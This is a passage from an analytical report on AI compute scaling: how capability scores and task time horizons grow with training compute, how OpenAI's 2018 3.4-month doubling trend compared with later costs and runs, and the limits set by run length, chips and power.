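The two charts combine easily. With an annual growth factor of g, log10 C rises by log10 g a year, and each unit of log10 C adds k to the score, so

yearly gain = k × log10 g

Halving the growth factor from 5x to 2.5x a year cuts the yearly gain from 0.70k to 0.40k, or by about 43%.

Estimating k requires a score with no upper limit, but a percentage can't rise past 100. The capability score by Ho, Denain and colleagues solves this by assigning each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal, and its percentage follows an S-curve as its capability rises. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

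Those two models are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The average k across the three LLaMA families is therefore about 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, with individual families ranging from 6.6 to 11.

| Growth in compute per year | Yearly gain (ECI points) | Ten-year multiplier | Ten-year gain (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 3.7 | about 9,500 | 37 |
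| 4x | 5.5 | 1.05 million | 55 |
| 5x | 6.4 | 9.8 million | 64 |
| 10x | 9.2 | 10 billion | 92 |

Large differences between ten-year compute multipliers translate into much smaller differences in performance. Over ten years, growth of 5x a year produces nine times as much compute as growth of 4x a year, but only a 16% larger gain in the index. If performance follows the logarithm of compute, a forecaster who gets the multiplier wrong by a factor of ten will get the index wrong by only 9 points.

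These gains come from training compute alone, and better methods add to them. If methods keep improving at 3x a year regardless of compute, a slowdown in compute growth from 5x to 2.5x a year reduces the combined gain by 26%, compared with 43% for the gain from compute alone.

### Small gains in accuracy, much longer tasks

One reply to Ord is that loss and test scores are poor measures of usefulness. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. If one mistake ruins the task, the model completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

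H = ln 0.5 / ln p

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, increasing H from 69 steps to 693.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. In a test of real models, each received a list of words with a number attached to each word, and had to keep a running total as words were named one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right, and the larger ones stayed accurate for more turns. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step also fell as a model's earlier mistakes built up in the conversation, though reasoning models largely avoided this. In a version that required many steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

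The reply to Ord based on compounding works only if errors on real tasks fall much faster than loss. When errors are rare, H, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling H means halving the error rate. If the error rate fell as slowly as loss does in the 2020 law, that would take a million times as much compute.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by e^3.69. Combining this with their average k, which relates capability to compute, suggests that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62, so doubling it takes about three times as much compute. This figure is rough because it combines two separate fits,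 and the models in the second fit also differed in their methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since methods barely differ within each family. The logarithm of the time horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four powers of ten, though it levelled off slightly at the highest compute. Most of these time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the paper doesn't present the evidence as decisive.

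Their theory also assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the compute that developers spend on experiments. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year, a doubling time of 7 months would lengthen to about 12. The theory would fail if AI researchers sped up progress without more compute.

The ability to do longer tasks may not be worth the cost of the extra compute. A commenter in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* notes that OpenAI has defended its spending by arguing that value grows exponentially along with cost. If a task is worth the wages it saves, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much, which can't offset a threefold rise in compute. The commenter considers this valuation too simple and asks for evidence on how value changes with capability. Developers also pay for training once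 but can sell the model's work many times. Ord concedes that real-world benefits may scale much better than technical scores.

### Moore's law and new methods

Another reply is that Moore's law also rested on exponentially growing inputs. Chip-makers improved their products while producing far more of them every year. Many products follow Wright's law, under which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, so progress in chips looks much less dramatic when plotted against production instead of time. The comparison shows that poor returns per unit of input needn't stop progress while inputs keep growing, but not that AI's inputs will keep growing. It also makes a forecast of performance depend even more on whether they do.

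The reply that new methods can shift the curve is easier to test. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, versus 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning. The slower trend covers ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the faster trend covers thirteen from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026.

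Training compute can't explain the faster pace. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase, gaining 14 points a year would require compute to grow 33-fold annually, and no estimate is close to that. More than half of the gain must have come from something other than larger training runs.

It is less clear that reasoning more than doubled the pace. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus set the next record almost a year later, only 0.3 points higher. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the record for models without reasoning rose 11 points in a year. The average of 6 points a year therefore depends heavily on GPT-4's early score, which has a 90% interval from 121 to 130. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI split the trend in April 2024, before any reasoning model, and found gains of 8 points a year before the split and 15 after. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found a break around that time, though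 their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated series that had none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures. The best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. A single leftward shift of the curve would explain the jump, but the faster trend requires repeated shifts, a steeper curve, or another fast-growing input. Developers were rapidly increasing two such inputs at the time, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success on tasks) and the compute used per answer. The index doesn't separate their effects.

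The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In a comment collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord argues that developers train reasoning models on the kinds of task that benchmarks measure, so benchmark scores are now weaker evidence of other abilities. According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the spacing of ECI scores depends on modelling assumptions, and a shared measurement problem could explain why ECI scores and METR's time horizons sped up together.

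Ord also doubts that gains from reinforcement learning can continue at this rate, but growth in the index has not slowed so far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. Extrapolating the reasoning trend gave about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, though they describe the result as one data point.

New methods can raise the yearly gain without faster growth in training compute, as Ord's critics say. This doesn't refute his claim about returns per unit of compute, because the index measures progress over time, not the compute needed to gain each point. If growth in training compute fell from 5x to 2.5x a year and nothing else changed, the yearly gain would drop from 14 points to about 11. If all other progress slowed in proportion, as Whitfill and his co-authors assume, it would drop to 8.

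### Ten million times the compute

Growth of 5x a year for a decade multiplies compute by almost ten million. Under the 2020 law, that increase would reduce loss by 55%. With the k from the LLaMA families, it would add 46 to 77 points to the index, or two to three times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the exponent of 0.62, it would make the tasks a model can complete about 20,000 times as long.

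None of these is a ten-million-fold gain in ability, and they differ so much that the multiplier alone doesn't indicate how capable the resulting models would be. A forecast of ability needs a separate, empirical claim about how performance changes with compute. The LLaMA estimate of k comes from twelve models, all smaller than today's largest, so using it for a ten-million-fold increase in compute extends a second straight line far beyond its data.

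## What happened to OpenAI's 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Unlike forecasts for 2035, this influential trend is old enough to compare with what followed. Extended to October 2026, it implies a training run about a million times larger than any with a public estimate. Several analysts correctly predicted early on that the trend couldn't last, and calculated when it would become unaffordable. Some of them also expected AI progress to rely less on adding compute, but that prediction has been less accurate.

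### What OpenAI measured and what it predicted

OpenAI plotted 15 systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information to estimate it. The earliest, AlexNet, was trained on two gaming graphics cards in five to six days, using about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, at the other end, used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, according to Carey (2018), a guest post for the research group AI Impacts. That is about 320,000 times as much, which OpenAI reports as more than 300,000. An increase of that size takes 18.3 doublings, or just over five years at 3.4 months each. OpenAI calculated that doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have produced only a 7-fold increase.

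Most of the growth came from using more chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most of the systems trained on 1 to 8 graphics chips, each rated at 1 to 2 trillion operations a second. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 chips, each rated at 5 to 10 trillion. The number of chips rose roughly tenfold and their speed fivefold. Spreading the training examples over still more chips then brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, developers partly overcame this limit with specialised chips, faster connections between them, and methods that were easy to run in parallel, such as automated searches for network designs.

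OpenAI gave several reasons why the trend might continue. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and developers could combine the new parallel methods. Companies still used most of their neural-network compute to run trained models, so they could move large numbers of chips to training. The hardware for the largest training runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI concluded that the trend could last "several more years" if the economic incentive was strong enough, and that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term."

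OpenAI also cautioned in the post that cost will eventually limit the number of chips and physics will limit their efficiency, and that no one can tell from past trends how long this one will last. In a later addendum, which extended the data back to 1959, OpenAI called itself "very uncertain" about future compute use. It never gave a figure for any future year.

OpenAI's argument that "absolute limits remain far away" is weaker than it looks. Spending was far below the limit, but the trend would have reached it within a few years. An increase from $5 million of hardware to $1 trillion, the world's annual hardware budget, is 200,000-fold, or 17.6 doublings. At 3.4 months per doubling and constant prices, a run on the trend line would have needed that entire budget by 2023.

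Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, went further than the post. Carey quotes him telling a committee of the US House of Representatives in 2018 that OpenAI expected the trend to continue "for the next 5 years" on proven hardware. Extended from AlphaGo Zero, the trend would have reached 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP by mid-2023. GPT-4, released that March, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 8,000 times less.

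### The line in October 2026

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, so October 2026 is 108 months later. The starting point is

1,860 × 8.64 × 10^19 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

and the number of doublings is

108 / 3.4 = 31.8

which multiplies compute by 2^31.8, or about 3.7 billion. The line therefore reaches

1.6 × 10^23 × 3.7 × 10^9 ≈ 6 × 10^32 FLOP

The extended line is at 1.2 million times the training compute of Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP), still the largest run with a public estimate from Epoch AI. On the 100 mm chart spanning fourteen powers of ten, Grok 4 would be 43 mm below the line.

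Using OpenAI's looser summary, a factor of 10 each year, lowers the 2026 figure to 1.6 × 10^32, but the starting point matters more. A line fitted to many dots usually misses the highest ones, and AlphaGo Zero seems to have been far above OpenAI's line. In *AI and Compute*, a CSET brief with the same title as OpenAI's post, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that the trend line was at 20,000 petaflop/s-days when GPT-3 appeared in 2020. A line with the same slope starting at AlphaGo Zero would have been at about a million by then. With CSET's lower starting point, the line reaches about 10^31 FLOP in October 2026, still 20,000 times Grok 4's training compute.

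Undisclosed runs in 2026 may well be larger than Grok 4, but spending limits how much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went into one run at Grok 4's estimated cost per operation, it would buy about 10^28 FLOP, or twenty times Grok 4's compute. Newer chips might double or triple this. Even then, the lower version of the line would be hundreds of times above the run, and the higher version more than ten thousand times above it.

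The true gap is probably wider, because developers use most of their compute for things other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

### When the line would become unaffordable

Two months after OpenAI's post, Ryan Carey calculated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. His calculation depended on the cost of the largest training run, how fast that cost was growing, and the most anyone would spend.

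- He put AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including earlier experiments. At the public price for Google's chips the final run would have cost $35 million, but he thought Google's internal costs were about a tenth of that.
- Compute was doubling every 3.5 months by his reckoning, while the price of a computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would therefore rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
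- For the US government, he set the limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the peak share that went to the Manhattan Project. For a private company he chose $20 billion, close to the annual research budgets of Amazon and Google at the time.

With these figures, a company could keep up for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. If specialised hardware made computation another thousand times cheaper, that would add 3 to 4 years. Carey's overall range was 3.5 to 10 years from July 2018, and he stressed that these were upper bounds, since the trend could also stop sooner. (His footnotes contain a small slip. They subtract the fall in prices from growth of 0.97 powers of ten a year, although a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 1.03. Correcting this shortens the estimates by three to ten months.)

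In a brief published by CSET in January 2022, Lohn and Musser estimated what training runs on the trend line would cost at cloud-computing prices. At the advertised price of a Google chip running at full speed, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. The trend line stood at just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, so a run of that size would have cost more than $450 million. They calculated that, if the trend continued, the cost of a run would match that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory, by October 2022 and that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. In October 2024 it would pass the Apollo programme's annual share of GDP, equivalent to about $450 billion.

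The cost of staying on the trend would exceed US GDP in June 2026 if the price of compute stayed constant, in November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

It seems odd at first that much cheaper computation would delay the crossing by only five or eleven months. But each time compute per dollar doubles, the budget covers just one more doubling of compute, and on this line a doubling takes 3.4 months. Let D be the doubling time of compute and P the doubling time of compute per dollar. After t months, the cost of the largest run has doubled t/D − t/P times. If the cost would reach a fixed limit after T months at constant prices, falling prices stretch the wait to

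t = T / (1 − D/P)

With D at 3.4 months, the wait is 8% longer if P is 48 months and 17% longer if P is 24. June 2026 is about 65 months after early 2021, so the delays are 5 and 11 months, as in the brief. Even if compute per dollar doubled every year, the wait would be only 40% longer, and Lohn and Musser note that the cost would still pass GDP before the end of the decade.

Errors in the other inputs shift the date just as little. A tenfold error in the starting cost moves it by 3.3 doublings, or 11 months. Lohn and Musser assumed that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, which they thought was probably too high. By December 2025, a model on the trend line would need all of those chips for three years. A supply ten times larger would move the date only to December 2026.

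The date, however, depends heavily on the slope. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2022 study of compute trends, warned in 2023 that the hardware cost of a single frontier model could in theory pass US GDP around the mid-2030s. By 2024 Jaime Sevilla, the study's lead author, put the growth in training costs at roughly threefold a year, compared with about tenfold on the OpenAI line. A cost that starts at $100 million in 2023 and triples every year takes between 11 and 12 years to reach $30 trillion, so it meets that limit nearly a decade later than the OpenAI line does.

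### Projected and actual costs

The next table compares the training costs projected by CSET's version of the line, at constant prices, with the estimated costs of real models. The 2023 and 2025 projections extend that line to the models' release dates.

| Model | Released | Projected cost on the line | Estimated actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | $9.4 million | $1.65 million to $4.6 million |
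| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about $9 billion | more than $100 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about $2.7 trillion | $490 million |

For GPT-3, the lower actual figure assumes chips running constantly at full speed, as the projections do. Lohn and Musser consider the higher one, from the cloud company Lambda, more realistic. The GPT-4 figure comes from a vague remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Meyer quotes. For Grok 4, Epoch AI got $490 million by multiplying the estimated 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, from the depreciation of the chips and the price of electricity, gave the same result, but both depend on the same uncertain number of chip-hours.

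By July 2025 the projected cost was about 5,500 times the actual cost. In June 2026, when the trend line projected a run costing more than US GDP, the most expensive run with a public estimate still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure comes from Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and shows the record rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4. Altman's figure for GPT-4 would make the increase less than fivefold, but it measures something different from Epoch AI's estimates, which spread the price of the hardware over its useful life. Renting the same chips typically costs about twice as much.

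Actual costs have also grown exponentially, but much more slowly. They rose 107-fold in just over five years, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to $490 million for Grok 4, or about 2.5-fold a year. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs for 45 frontier models and found growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continued. Starting from Grok 4, growth at that rate would have brought the cost of the largest run to about $1 billion by the spring of 2026. No public estimate is that high yet, though developers have disclosed little about their latest models.

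These numbers also suggest that the trend ended before it reached the spending limits in the two forecasts. When GPT-3 came out, a training run on the trend line would have cost $9.4 million, which any large technology company could afford, and GPT-3 used less than a fifth of that compute. Known runs have never come close to Carey's $20 billion. The cause may instead have been the need for large dedicated clusters, as Epoch AI suggests.

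### Ended in 2018 or still going in 2020

People disagreed for years about whether the trend had stopped. Measured by the largest known training runs, it ended at about the time OpenAI described it. AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days in October 2017 and GPT-3 took 3,640 in May 2020, slightly less than one doubling in 31 months. The 3.4-month trend implies about nine doublings. GPT-3 was still the largest known run in early 2021.

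Lohn and Musser compared GPT-3 with the fitted line. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", and their chart appears to support this. Yet on the day GPT-3 came out, the line stood at 20,000 petaflop/s-days, 5.6 times what GPT-3 used. OpenAI's chart of both eras covers about eighteen powers of ten, so if it is 100 mm tall, that shortfall is only 4 mm. AlphaGo Zero is about 50-fold above the line, which is more than twice that distance on the page. Next to that much scatter, GPT-3 looks roughly on trend.

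The same brief also says that the trend may already have begun to slow. It cites GPT-3, which fell below the line, and a plan by Nvidia researchers for a trillion-parameter model that would have taken 42,000 petaflop/s-days. Even if that model had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the line. The two statements are compatible only if a slowdown of that size counts as "more or less uninterrupted", as it easily can seem to on a chart that covers so many powers of ten.

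Both measures have a weakness. Comparing two record runs depends entirely on the compute estimates for those runs, and the one for AlphaGo Zero is in doubt. If Epoch AI's much lower figure of 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP is right, GPT-3 took about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is almost nine doublings in 31 months, or one every 3.5 months, so growth between the two models would match OpenAI's trend almost exactly instead of showing a standstill. But some other system would then have held the record in 2017. OpenAI's count for Google's neural translation system is 79 petaflop/s-days, about ten times the lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, so the record itself would have grown more slowly.

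A fitted line is slow to reflect a change in growth, because most of the data points in 2020 still came from the years of fast growth. The slowdown became unmistakable only as new models fell further below the earlier trend. GPT-4 used about 1/75 of the training compute that CSET's version of the trend line projected for its release date, and Grok 4 used about 1/940.

### Faster growth as bad news

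OpenAI presented the trend as a reason to prepare for "systems far outside today's capabilities". In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. He argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated both what each unit of it achieved and how long the growth could last. Progress should therefore slow fairly soon, and the systems that exist by then should be less impressive than people had hoped.

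Suppose, as a rough approximation, that performance rises with the logarithm of compute and that compute alone explains the progress from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Compute grew 300,000-fold (5.5 powers of ten) over that period. Someone who thought it had grown only 7-fold (0.85 powers of ten), in line with Moore's law, would overestimate the progress from each tenfold increase by a factor of about 6.5.

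Garfinkel points out that people in other fields usually treat fast-growing inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, worry that exponentially growing research budgets produce new drugs at only a steady pace. He thinks anyone who reads the AI data more optimistically should explain why AI is different.

Garfinkel considers one such explanation, which is that AI may need a certain amount of compute to match the human brain, and fast growth means reaching that threshold sooner. To support this, someone would have to estimate the threshold, show that compute will reach it before growth stops, and show that this much compute is nearly sufficient for human-level systems. Garfinkel doubts that anyone can do all three convincingly.

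Carey had tried the first two steps. His median estimate for simulating a human brain through eighteen years of life was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached by early 2022. Training Grok 4 took about 5.8 million in 2025, so the largest runs have roughly reached that level, about three and a half years later than the trend implied. This doesn't settle the third step, because the underlying estimates of the brain's computing power span more than eleven powers of ten, and Carey assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as a person's.

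Garfinkel was right that the growth in compute was unsustainable. He also expected progress to slow, but so far it has not. Capability scores have risen faster since 2024 than before. But much of that acceleration came from reasoning methods and other inputs besides training compute, so it is weak evidence against his claim about the returns to compute.

### How the sceptics' predictions turned out

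Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend should break within two to three years at the latest, and "certainly well before 2026". Carey had given it at most ten years. Both predictions were right, but they were fairly safe, because if the trend had continued, a training run would have cost more than a country produces in a year.

Their broader forecast was that AI progress would have to rely less on additional compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. They expected growth in compute to slow gradually rather than stop. But they thought OpenAI had turned from building a larger model to adapting GPT-3 for particular products, and they expected this shift to continue. Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3.

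Compute for frontier models has grown about 4- to 5-fold a year, well below OpenAI's rate but far above Moore's law. Even starting from the high estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the compute record doubled about every 8 months up to Grok 4. In April 2024, two years after the CSET brief, Sevilla told Meyer that the slower trend, which doubled about every six months, was "still a straight line, and it keeps pointing up".

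Developers also overcame the technical obstacle that CSET emphasised. Lohn and Musser thought traffic between chips was arguably the main barrier to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more processors. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours are equivalent to 100,000 chips working for about 100 days.

Their estimate for GPT-4 was much more accurate than their general forecast. They assumed that it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. The later estimate of its compute is about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, and Altman indicated that it cost more than $100 million. Their calculation was within about a factor of two even though the size they assumed was probably at least ten times too large, given reports of 1 to 1.8 trillion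 parameters. They used an equation for the compute that a language model needs rather than the 3.4-month trend, which implied a run of about 18 million petaflop/s-days by GPT-4's release.

Some people in the industry, by contrast, predicted too much growth. Meyer reports that in August 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. The most expensive 2025 run with a public estimate cost about a twentieth of the $10 billion figure.

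## What the line demands in chips, power, money and time

OpenAI's 2018 trend would soon have cost more than anyone could pay. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year is slower and can last longer, but it needs the same inputs. A developer who wants more training compute can use more chips, buy faster ones, run them for longer, or run them closer to full speed. Each option has a limit that a chart of total compute doesn't show.

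### Four factors behind one line

Training compute is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × running time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, or 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the chips could have done 8.9 × 10^26 operations at full speed. The run used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 56%. This is above the usual 30 to 50%, so xAI may have done part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be off.

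Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of the first three factors, using models from 2018 onwards that were among the top ten by training compute. The table's intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and its shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth | Ten-year multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x (1.50–1.91) | 40% | 190 |
| Running time | 1.53x (1.37–1.71) | 33% | 70 |
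| Speed per chip | 1.41x (1.36–1.48) | 27% | 31 |
| Product of the three | 3.65x | 100% | 410,000 |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17x (3.74–4.62) | | 1.6 million |

The product is lower than the direct estimate because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Among models with figures for all three factors, the product grew 4.27x a year, which agrees with the direct estimate.

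Epoch AI left utilisation out because estimates existed for only 22 models. Among those models, utilisation rose about 1.1x a year. It can't exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5.

On a logarithmic chart, three straight lines add up to another straight line, so you can't tell from the total that one of them is about to flatten. Running time will probably flatten first.

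### Runs can't keep getting longer

Suppose the largest run lasts three months and runs lengthen 1.5x a year, close to the measured rate. After t years a run lasts 3 × 1.5^t months. It reaches twelve months when

t = ln 4 / ln 1.5 = 3.4 years

After ten years, a training run would last 173 months, or more than 14 years. To finish at the end of the decade, it would have to start more than four years before the decade began.

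If running time stopped growing today and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5x a year to 5 / 1.5 = 3.3x. The ten-year multiplier would fall by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58, from 9.8 million to 170,000. If runs first lengthened from three months to a year and then stopped lengthening, running time would still contribute a factor of 4. The multiplier would then be about 680,000, a fourteenth of what the straight line gives.

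Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates when that slowdown could begin. Training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4x a year. Their training compute grew 4.8x a year from 2020, but it would have grown only 3.2x a year if every model's hardware had run for one year. The two fitted lines meet in March 2029, when actual runs would last a full year. The article gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030 in one place and 2026 to 2036 in another. The wider interval is more plausible because only 19 models had the data needed to fit the one-year line.

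The one-year limit is an assumption, but there is a good reason to expect some limit of this size. A developer who has to release a model by a certain date can start now or wait. Waiting leaves less time for the run but allows better chips, better methods and a bigger budget. If these together improve at a continuous rate r, and the developer can't upgrade during the run, then a run of T years achieves an amount of effective compute proportional to

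T × e^(−rT)

which is largest at T = 1/r. With hardware capacity growing 2.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, the combined rate is 7.5x, r is ln 7.5 = 2.0, and the best length is half a year. Epoch AI mentions the same figure, six months, as the result of its most aggressive scenario. If progress slowed to 3x a year in total, the best length would rise to eleven months, so longer runs could make up for a little of a slowdown elsewhere. Even runs of three years would only postpone the meeting of the two lines to 2031.

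### One system in 2030

Without longer runs, growth has to come from the hardware. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025 and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the ten most powerful when they began operating. Performance grew 2.5x a year. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that growth came from more chips and half from faster ones. They extended the trends to June 2030, starting from xAI's Colossus, the most powerful system in their data in March 2025. The last column of the table continues the same rates to March 2035, beyond the paper's own projection.

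| | Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | June 2030 | March 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2 × 10^20 | 2.5x | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^24 |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 1.6x | 2 million | 22 million |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0x | 9 GW | 180 to 310 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9x | $200 billion | $4.3 trillion |

The range for power in 2035 comes entirely from rounding. The paper gives the past doubling time for power needs as one year in one passage and 13 months in another, and only the 13-month figure leads to 9 GW in 2030.

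Supercomputers improve 2.5x a year, but the ones that companies own improved 3.0x a year, if their speed is measured in the fastest number format each chip supports. Training runs that lengthen 1.4x a year bring this to 4.2x, which matches the 4 to 5x annual growth in compute for the largest runs. Part of the 3.0x came from a switch from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones, which chips process faster. Developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times, so this source of growth is limited too.

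The largest company systems also had about ten times the performance that the largest known runs needed. Even if no one built new hardware, the largest runs could keep growing 5x a year for 17 months.

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the first of the three requirements for 2030 to limit growth. Two million chips would be between 1% and 27% of world production that year, depending on how fast factories expand. A cost of $200 billion, plus perhaps $90 billion for the buildings, is large but in line with plans companies had announced by 2025, such as OpenAI's Stargate project, with up to $500 billion over four years. Nine gigawatts is the output of nine nuclear reactors, far more than any industrial site uses. It is also nearly as much as the world's AI chips recently drew, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at just over 10 GW before the overheads of servers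 and buildings.

Power for individual training runs has grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimates that training drew about 5 MW for GPT-3, 19 MW for GPT-4 and 110 MW for Grok 3. Power draw grew 1.9x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3. Nearly all of that growth came from using more chips, since the power each chip draws rises only a few percent a year.

So far, construction has kept up with the paper's trend. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest site in November 2026, at 1,037 MW. xAI's Colossus 2 had 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures cover only the computing hardware, while Pilz and colleagues include cooling and other overheads. Adding a typical 20% for these brings New Carlisle to about 1.2 GW, which their trend doesn't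 reach until mid-2027. But the power estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so New Carlisle may be on the trend rather than ahead of it.

The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Overheads bring that to about 2.7 GW, compared with 2 GW on the paper's trend. The power of the largest site would then have to more than triple in two years to reach 9 GW by June 2030.

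The plans look slower than the growth of the last two years. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, it would reach 3.8 GW of computing hardware by May 2028, compared with 2.3 GW under current plans. Larger projects may still appear, but a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a site due by then should already be under construction. Epoch AI's list is incomplete, so it may be missing such a site.

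Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months. It has grown faster than power because newer chips do more work per watt. Developers can spread one run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. That helps when one local grid can't supply enough electricity, but it doesn't reduce the total power or number of chips needed.

### New chips and the total stock

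The number of chips that exist limits how many a training run can use. Growth in new chip capacity fell from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5x a year since 2024. It may have slowed further during the later period, but Epoch AI found that change statistically insignificant, and it may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, begin to count. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

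The stock of AI chips can grow at a different rate from annual sales for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (one H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one H100). The stock had tripled during the year, so about 13 million of those were new. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, they add 33 million, and the stock grows 2.7x to 53 million. Another year of 2.5x sales growth would bring the stock to 137 million, an increase of 2.6x. The stock's growth rate falls towards 2.5x even though sales growth stays the same. If sales instead stayed at their 2025 level, the stock would still grow by two thirds in 2026. A chart of the stock therefore shows a slowdown later than a chart of sales does.

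For training compute, the important comparison is between the largest run and the chips available. Once run length is fixed and utilisation is steady, a run that grows 5x a year needs hardware that grows 5x a year. If sales of new chips grow 2.5x, the run's share of them doubles annually:

share after t years = initial share × (5 / 2.5)^t

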